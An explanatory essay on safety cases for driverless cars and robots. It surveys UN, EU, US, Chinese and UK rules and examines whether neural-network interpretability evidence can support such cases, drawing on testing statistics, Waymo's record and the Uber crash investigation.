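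Two teams that study language models have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into readable parts and describing how they interact. By December 2026, the team had shifted its priorities towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that inspect activations. One reason is concern that models will do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make problems harder to catch from their output alone. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

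*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises work by the company Goodfire, which argues that a language model's neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one type of model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised prediction error by only 2.9%. If action experts are similar, researchers could perhaps do without autoencoders and the errors they introduce. But a small rise in average prediction error would not be enough to show this for a robot, because OpenVLA stopped working after a reconstruction that lost 0.1% of the variance.

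## What regulators ask of a safety case

More and more authorities will let a driverless car onto the road only if its manufacturer submits a safety case. The rules for road vehicles require evidence about how the car behaves, how the company manages risk and what happens once the car is in service, but so far they don't seem to require anyone to look inside the car's networks. Experts at the UN have only begun to discuss whether this evidence is enough for a car driven by a single network. European guidance for aircraft and European law on machinery already go further.

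### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that can turn out to be false. Evidence is anything that is relevant to the claim, such as test results, analyses or maintenance records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A claim such as "this shuttle is safe enough for this town" is too broad to test, so the company divides it into narrower claims until it can support each one directly.

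Suppose one of those claims is that the shuttle stops for pedestrians at marked crossings after dark. At 50 km/h, the shuttle needs about 26 metres to stop if the software takes half a second to react and the brakes then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The company can argue that the claim holds if the detector reports a pedestrian from at least 30 metres away, the planner then commands braking, and the brakes slow the shuttle at that rate on a wet road.

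For the detector, the company might pull a dummy across a test track 300 times at night. If the detector misses with probability $p$, the chance that it finds the dummy in all of $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of faultless runs needed to support a given miss rate with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Three hundred faultless runs support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, but 1% is far too high for a pedestrian crossing. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs. The company will probably turn to simulation, and its safety case will then also have to claim that the simulator reproduces what the sensors would deliver on a wet night. The company could support that claim by repeating some of the track tests in the simulator and comparing the results.

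An assessor looks for gaps in the argument. For example, if every dummy was an upright adult, the tests don't cover children or people in wheelchairs. The company can run more tests or narrow the claim, for example by excluding operation in heavy rain. It can also monitor the shuttle in service. If the logs show that the detector often doesn't detect pedestrians until they are 20 metres away, the argument has failed, regardless of the track results.

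This argument treats the network as a component with a measured miss rate, like a brake with a measured failure rate, so it doesn't depend on why the network recognises a pedestrian. Standards such as UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 offer more detailed guidance, but only a law or an authority can make a company explain how the network works.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted two rules on automated driving systems with closely matching technical content. There are two because they fall under separate agreements, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law-firm blog. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU and Japan, approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China,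 and is a template that each country has to turn into national law. Twelve parties voted for the global regulation and three abstained, according to the session reports in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected the rules to take effect sooner, within about a month.

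Both rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions, including those that may ask a person in the car to take over. Such a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules don't define this standard with a single number. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to use the competent driver as a general benchmark for any technology. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and authorities would not presume any one method to be better. One company might compare crash rates, while another might model how quickly an attentive driver would brake in each situation.

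*Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, summarises the draft as covering the driving task, interaction with users, the manufacturer's safety management system, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from design to the end of a vehicle's life. Authorities audit these procedures and review the safety case.

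Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that their simulators are credible. Regulators will also check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover the conditions it could reasonably foresee, according to Inside Global Tech. In March 2026, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

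Once the cars are in service, manufacturers must monitor them and report significant safety events. Crashes are rare, so regulators are also interested in warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Both can be measured without knowing whether a neural network or hand-written code was driving.

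Each vehicle must also store safety-relevant data. An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, requires a recorder for automated lane keeping, but that recorder mainly logs events, such as when the system was switched on or asked the driver to take over. Investigators can't use a log of events alone to rerun the network on an altered scene.

The draft global regulation included a statement on artificial intelligence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a paper by OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle manufacturers and their suppliers, on clarifying that statement. But none of the official summaries mentions a duty to explain a network's decisions. In October 2026, governments were still discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, which they would have less reason to do if the regulation already required manufacturers to explain how such a network decides.

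In September 2026, the UK pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and some assessment instructions that correspond to no requirement.

### Rules in force or on the way elsewhere

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in a car park where they park themselves. It defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Its definition of operational safety includes hazards that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection or a misleading shadow. This matters for neural networks because a network that mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road may be doing exactly what it learned in training.

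This regulation does require some explanation of the design. The manufacturer must outline the software architecture, describe the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined", and explain in general terms the design measures that keep the vehicle safe when something fails or conditions are bad. A company could probably do all of this without knowing why its network braked on a particular occasion.

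California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a structured safety case for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

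The test miles alone prove little about the risk of fatal crashes. On US roads, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. By the formula above, a company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate, nearly 5,000 times the mileage of one test phase. The department therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case and later oversight. Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and the department can limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather in which it operates. The announcement mentions no requirement to explain a network.

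China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation but adds more detailed provisions. A summary by GlobalAutoRegs describes fairly specific requirements. For example, if the person in the car doesn't take over when asked, the system must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic and switch on the hazard lights. The summary does not mention any explanation of the network.

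The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to drive safely and legally. The principles for judging safety must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, not to assign blame. A company must give the inspectors information, but the Act does not separately require it to make a network explainable. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

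The United States has no binding federal rule for automated driving systems. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and collecting comments until 31 July 2027. The agency's list of possible chapters includes safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment, but nothing specifically about AI or explanations. As a party to the 1998 agreement, the United States is expected to begin a process for adopting some or all of the global regulation, though it may decide against adoption.

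### Aircraft and robots

Aviation regulators have been more explicit. In 2024, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists or works with pilots and other users. The guidance treats explainability as a goal in its own right, with different explanations for different audiences. Users need timely explanations that help them judge whether to rely on an output. Developers and investigators need more detail, so applicants should record the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved in flight. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards turning such guidance into rules.

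Aviation differs from cars partly in who can use an explanation. A pilot can reject a recommendation, so an explanation can prevent an accident. In a driverless car, nobody can act on an explanation in time, and its main users are the engineers or investigators who look at the data afterwards. EASA's goal of explaining behaviour after a flight is therefore the more relevant model for road vehicles.

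The main law for robots in the EU is the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. It comes close to requiring explanations. Where relevant, machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with some autonomy must communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what it is going to do and why". For certain safety software, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, so that an authority can check it. An outside body must assess some safety components that use machine learning.

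It is less clear how much this will achieve. A robot policy whose training ended before it left the factory might not count as self-evolving. A VLA could also comply by displaying a sentence such as "I am moving the bowl because you asked me to" while it replays a movement from its training. The regulation requires the message to be comprehensible, but a comprehensible message can still give the wrong reason for the robot's movement.

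The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. As adopted in 2024, the Act counted AI as high-risk if it performed a safety function in a machine that needs outside assessment. An amendment has since postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For AI built into regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. During the negotiations, lawmakers also debated leaving machinery to its own regulation, so that regulation is the more reliable guide for robot manufacturers. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars, because the EU regulates those through type approval.

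| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the manufacturer must show | Duty to explain the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objections possible until late January 2027 | Safety of a competent, careful driver, through a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring | None apparent, under discussion |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established, needs national law | As above | As above |
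| EU 2022/1426 | In force, last amended version March 2026 | No more risk than comparable manual driving | Design and architecture only |
| California | Adopted April 2026, phasing in | Test miles and a safety case | None announced |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | New types July 2027, all types July 2028 | Specified behaviour, such as safe stops | None in the published summary |
| UK, 2024 Act | Full scheme planned for late 2027 | Safe and legal driving | None in the Act |
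| US federal guidance | Voluntary, under revision | Nothing binding | None |
| EASA | Guidance, formal specifications proposed | Objectives for trustworthy AI | Yes, for users, developers and investigators |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety requirements, some with outside assessment | Partly: planned actions and reasons, where relevant |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | High-risk duties from August 2028 | Controls on risk, data and oversight | Partly: output that users can interpret |

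### The argument over black boxes

Two UN expert groups are now discussing what the road rules leave out. One deals with AI in vehicles generally. In April 2026, its catalogue listed 23 risks, including poisoned training data and "blackbox behaviour", with standards that might help manage each one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA and CLEPA submitted a text with 14 risks instead.

The members' comments on the next draft differed widely. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France preferred the secretariat's wording on how to manage blackbox behaviour. OICA and CLEPA wanted to reduce the table of risk management practices to the titles of standards and other references. The American Automotive Policy Council, an industry group, argued that the document should state facts in neutral language and not pre-empt future regulation. Germany and Japan wanted it to recommend requirements, for example on datasets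 and the thresholds a system must meet in tests.

The dispute is largely about whether the document should describe risks or set requirements. Even a strongly worded catalogue of risks would not be a rule, and listing black-box behaviour in it would not require manufacturers to explain their networks. They might instead run more tests or add a second system that can stop the car.

The other group maintains the two UN rules on automated driving, and its discussion is closer to creating a legal duty. In October 2026, Japan presented a paper on end-to-end systems. Japan acknowledged advantages such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps, but raised concerns that people can see little of how such a system decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. It proposed to identify the issues,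 then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules.

Japan summarised the views that governments and companies sent in, in a later update. GlobalAutoRegs reports broad agreement that explainability and root cause analysis are important, but also that Regulation No. 185 generally works for end-to-end systems and should not treat them as a special case. Japan now wants to explore explainability as a basis for finding and correcting causes, and to move on to possible changes to the regulation or its guidance.

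Japan's intended use of explanations would set a fairly high standard for them, because engineers can correct a fault only if the explanation is faithful. For example, if a car stopped because of its own past motion, retraining it on more images of pedestrians will not correct the fault. However, a duty to find causes after an accident would not require manufacturers to explain ordinary driving, or to explain anything before approval.

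The Netherlands has instead proposed an AI management system. Authorities would check how a company handles its training data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. This would avoid special AI tests for each product and a new approval for every model update, which makes it attractive to companies that retrain their networks often.

But avoiding re-approval is hard to reconcile with a text from the AI group. It treats a retrained system as a new version, which the company must validate and have assessed again before distributing the update. Both can hold if the company does the reassessment under audited procedures, but the authority would then rely on those procedures without checking each new network. A general audit wouldn't reveal some of the changes that retraining can cause. For example, when Schinagl and colleagues trained a lidar detector on a different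 dataset, the detector relied on different parts of a car.

Industry groups mostly want the rules to stay neutral between technologies. OICA and CLEPA welcomed the UN rules partly because a safety case leaves room for innovation. In its comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) also supported technology-neutral guidance. This is reasonable because a rule written around today's networks could soon be out of date, and conventional software can also be too complex for anyone to follow. But neutral rules can treat a network whose failures nobody can trace the same as a system whose engineers can find the faulty stage in a log.

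The group's mandate for its next phase favours the industry's position. The group must make proposals that are performance-based and technology-neutral, and it decides by consensus. Under those conditions, it would be hard to adopt a requirement specifically to explain neural networks. The group could more easily require every manufacturer to be able to find the cause of a serious failure and show that the correction works, because that requirement applies to any technology. A manufacturer that uses an end-to-end network might still have to study some of the network's internals to comply.

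### The timetable to 2029

The next phase begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end systems on the agenda. The main dates after that are:

- **30 January 2027:** the period for objections to Regulation No. 185 ends.
- **March 2027:** WP.29 is due to adopt the guidance document for both UN rules.
- **June 2027:** the AI group is due to deliver its formal reference document, after GlobalAutoRegs reported a one-year extension of its mandate.
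- **January 2028:** a first set of draft amendments to the UN rules is due, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
- **January 2029:** the final drafts of this phase are due.

A binding duty to explain could take longer than these dates suggest. The UN working party approved the draft of Regulation No. 185 in January 2026, and WP.29 voted in June. The regulation can take effect no earlier than a year after the working party's approval. At the same pace, an amendment drafted by January 2028 would apply from early 2029, and one drafted by January 2029 would apply from early 2030.

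Until then, much depends on how authorities interpret the existing rules. They can compare interpretations at UN workshops that run until November 2028. Because the rules let manufacturers choose much of their evidence, an assessor can already ask why test results for an end-to-end network should hold on roads where nobody has tested it.

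## Can knowledge of a network's internals support a safety case?

An assessor who asks why test results should hold on untested roads needs some evidence beyond the tests themselves. Knowledge of the network's internals is one candidate, and the argument for including it runs as follows:

1. Road tests can't cover events that are rare but serious.
2. Evidence about a network's internals can show how it will behave in situations nobody has tested.
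3. Present methods produce such evidence reliably enough.
4. The evidence therefore belongs in the safety case.

The premise about testing is well supported, but the premise about current methods is not, so the conclusion holds for only some uses of the evidence.

### How many miles would be enough?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula for faultless test runs, a fleet with no fatal crashes would have to drive about $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or 275 million, miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise it to about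 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the benchmark, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer than human drivers.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to support a claim that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

All of this assumes that the same system drives every mile. Retraining changes the network, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. At five million miles a week, a company would have to leave its network unchanged for 55 weeks to reach 275 million. It can count the old network's miles if it shows that the new network is no more dangerous, but it needs evidence other than those miles to show that.

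Comparing the two networks' internals might help. If the new detector relies on different parts of a car, as Schinagl and colleagues found after training on another dataset, engineers have a reason to discount the old record. Concluding from similar attribution maps that the record still applies would be much riskier, since the maps cover only the analysed scenes.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

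Waymo has now driven almost this far, which is an objection to the premise about testing. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million of these miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

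This is strong evidence about injuries on city streets. It is inconclusive about deaths, because Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't cover freeways, because the human benchmark excludes them. The figures also combine every software release. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total and that studies of automatic braking likewise combine several manufacturers' systems. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who warns that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. A company also needs a safety case before it deploys a system, when most of this record doesn't exist yet.

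On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. For that reason, the problem could not have shown up in its injury statistics.

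The department banned Waymo from freeways because of how its cars behaved, and it will lift the ban on the same basis. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo has to prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely. This does not require Waymo to explain how the cars' networks work.

But the ban was the second restriction of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July, but its cars still entered construction zones. A car might do this because it fails to recognise a closure, or because it recognises the closure and plans a path through it anyway. The two faults look the same from the outside but need different corrections.

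Tests leave gaps, but knowledge of a network's internals isn't necessarily needed to fill them. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, accelerated testing and mathematical modelling, though they expect some uncertainty to remain even with these methods. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

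### Do internals predict behaviour outside the tests?

Knowledge of a network's internals clearly can support a safety case in some cases. An engineer who finds that a policy brakes in response to a dashboard light can predict that it won't stop for a pedestrian, even if it passes every test on recorded data.

The objection is that finding a harmful mechanism is a much stronger reason to expect failure than finding a sound one is to expect success, because another influence may take over from the sound mechanism in a different scene. For example, π0.5 did use the true location of a moved object, but a more direct route from the instruction usually overrode it.

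Detecting a dangerous shortcut in a network can shift engineers' confidence much more than failing to detect one. In a hypothetical example, engineers think there is a 10% chance that a network relies on such a shortcut. They examine its internals with a method that detects these shortcuts 60% of the time and raises a false alarm for 5% of networks without one. If the method reports a shortcut, the probability rises from 10% to 57%. If it reports nothing, the probability falls only to about 4.5%. That reduction is useful but falls far short of the confidence needed at a pedestrian crossing, and the method's detection rate for real driving networks is unknown.

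Another difficulty is that researchers study a network's internals on the inputs they have. The autoencoder that reconstructed X-VLA's activations almost perfectly in LIBERO did badly on a different simulated robot. An account of a network can therefore fail in the unfamiliar conditions it was needed for.

A defender can reply that test results have to be extrapolated too, and that an assessor with both kinds of evidence can judge safety better than one with test results alone. This seems right, because two detectors with equal test scores may rely on different features, one on the outlines of cars and the other on reflective licence plates. An engineer who knew this would test the second detector on cars with dirty plates. The internal evidence helps the engineer choose what to test, though it doesn't show that the detector is safe.

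### Are the methods reliable enough?

The premise about present methods is not true in general. Three attribution methods gave three different explanations of how the same lidar detector recognises a car. Attribution patching worked nearly as well as real patching on GR00T N1.7 but was almost useless on π0.5, and researchers learned this only by also doing the real patching.

Engineers don't have to trust a method, though, if they check each finding by experiment. If an attribution map suggests that a detector relies on licence plates, they can cover the plates and see whether detection gets worse. For a safety case, it hardly matters whether the map is itself evidence or only a hint that led to the experiment, as long as the company presents the experiment.

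An experiment of this kind cannot confirm a report that there was nothing to find. The premise therefore holds for particular findings that an experiment has confirmed, but not for a general claim that nothing is wrong with the network.

Weak evidence can also do harm, because an assessor might give a convincing heat map more weight than a dull table of missed detections. It is more sensible to use internal evidence to support narrow claims, and to state what it can't support, than to exclude it.

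### What the standards and companies include

The technical standards allow evidence about a network's internals. UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous products and sets no pass mark for safety. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on AI in road vehicles, including hazards that arise from a network's inadequate output even when no part is broken. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and validating a whole automated driving system. A company could probably pursue the aims of these standards through requirements, data and tests, without explaining a network's individual decisions.

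*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for the machine-learning part of a safety case. The method covers safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment in turn, and each stage adds an argument and evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an object detector for automated driving.

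The University of York's *Interpretability techniques* gives more specific guidance. It recommends that developers first set a requirement for how interpretable a system needs to be, for example that engineers can explain single decisions in order to find the cause of an accident. They then choose a type of explanation that meets the requirement, consider how it affects the choice of model, and finally pick a technique. Working in this order should stop a company from making heat maps first and then looking for a claim they could support. The guidance also warns that some techniques produce output too technical for most of the people who need an explanation.

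According to Waymo's public description, its safety case includes an explanation of the system, the methods and metrics used to validate it, and the test results. The company assesses each new combination of hardware and software against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation. The description doesn't mention explanations of a network's decisions, but it is only a summary, so the full case may contain some.

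### Finding hazards during development

Internal evidence is most useful while engineers are still looking for faults, because a false lead wastes only their time. Researchers have used it to find that PointPillars mistakes gaps in the ground returns for objects, and that one planner's traffic-light score depended on a car close ahead.

Behavioural tests also find hazards, often with less effort. Researchers moved an object and saw robot arms return to its old position. They looked inside the model only afterwards, to learn why.

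In a safety case, interpretability work can support a claim that the company searched for certain kinds of shortcut, tested what it found and corrected the faults, but not a claim that no shortcuts remain.

### Investigating a crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Investigators at the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, could reconstruct from its logs what the system had taken her for and where it expected her to go:

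| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
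| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it usually treated her as stationary. If it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it treated her as moving with the traffic in the next lane. It never detected that she was crossing.

The log also shows that the system detected her in time. When it first labelled her a bicycle, the car was about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits, leaving aside any processing delay. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid her, and by design it then suppressed braking for another second. The operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators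 and its safety culture, problems that no analysis of a network would have uncovered.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of the software. Uber reported that this version detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the new version contained other changes, the result doesn't show how much the corrected path prediction contributed.

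A log of readable outputs was enough to find a fault worth correcting, without knowing why the classifier wavered between "vehicle" and "other". An end-to-end planner might not produce such a log, and investigators would then have to rerun the network on altered scenes, as in the example of the erased pedestrian. They would need the raw sensor data, the exact version of the network and any random noise it used. This is a promising use of interpretability because investigators have one event to reproduce and can test each explanation against it.

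### Alarms during operation

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake hard unnecessarily. An alarm based on a network's activations has the same problem. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs on one ride in 10,000, and an alarm catches 95% of these failures but also goes off on 1% of normal rides. In a fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week, it would catch 47 or 48 of 50 failures each week and raise about 5,000 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the car only slows down a little each time, but not if it stops on a freeway.

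The evidence for such alarms is mixed. MIND performed very well in simulation, but on a real robot it was not clearly better than chance. A lidar detector's ordinary confidence score was better at spotting false detections than every measure based on attributions.

A safety case can still include an alarm, because a company can measure how often the alarm misses failures or goes off falsely, as it would for any other component. The argument then depends on those rates, not on whether the alarm's features are named correctly, though good names may help an engineer investigate an alarm later.

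### Direct proof of safety

No present method can prove from a network's internals that a driverless car is safe. A proof needs a precise statement of what has to be true, and nobody can specify which possible point clouds contain a pedestrian. Explaining most of a network is also not enough, because OpenVLA failed when a reconstruction left out only a tiny part.

Proofs are realistic for small controllers whose inputs are named quantities, such as the distance to a pedestrian. A company might prove that its controller commands braking whenever the detector reports a pedestrian within 30 metres. This would remove one source of doubt, but the company would still need to test how often the detector misses pedestrians.

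### A sample claim and its weak points

The shuttle company that has to show its vehicle stops at crossings could use internal evidence for a narrower claim, such as this one: "At marked crossings on its route, the shuttle's planner brakes because of the pedestrian, and not because the shuttle was already slowing down." With invented figures, the evidence might be:

- Engineers took 1,000 recorded approaches in which the planner braked, erased the pedestrian and replaced the shuttle's motion history with one of constant speed. The planner no longer braked in 970 of them.
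- They put the pedestrian back and kept the constant speed. The planner braked in 990.
- At one layer, they copied activations from the runs with a pedestrian into the runs without one. This made the planner brake in 900 cases, while activations from other empty crossings did so in 10.
- In 300 closed-loop simulations that began at constant speed, the shuttle stopped every time.

This is better evidence than most published studies offer, and an assessor should still challenge a good deal of it:

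- In ten approaches, the planner ignored a visible pedestrian. These matter more than the other 990, and the company should explain each one.
- In 30 approaches, it braked for nobody. It may have reacted to the crossing itself, or to traces that the editing left behind. Erasing a litter bin of similar size would show how much the editing alone affects the plan.
- If the recordings come from 20 crossings on dry evenings, they are far from 1,000 independent tests.
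- The company reports one layer. The assessor should ask how many others the engineers tried first.
- Like the 300 track runs with a dummy, the 300 simulations support only a failure rate below 1%, even if the simulator is realistic.
- A planner can brake for the right reason and still brake too late, so the claim says nothing about stopping distance.
- The results apply to one version of the network, and the company would have to repeat the work after retraining.

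The hardest question is whether the analysis would have found the fault if it had been there, which the company could test by planting the fault. It could train 20 copies of the planner to rely on the shuttle's own deceleration, mix them with 20 sound copies and give all 40 to analysts who don't know which are which. If the analysts identified 18 of the faulty copies and wrongly flagged one sound copy, the assessor could estimate a detection rate of roughly 90% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the detection rate for accidental faults could well be lower.
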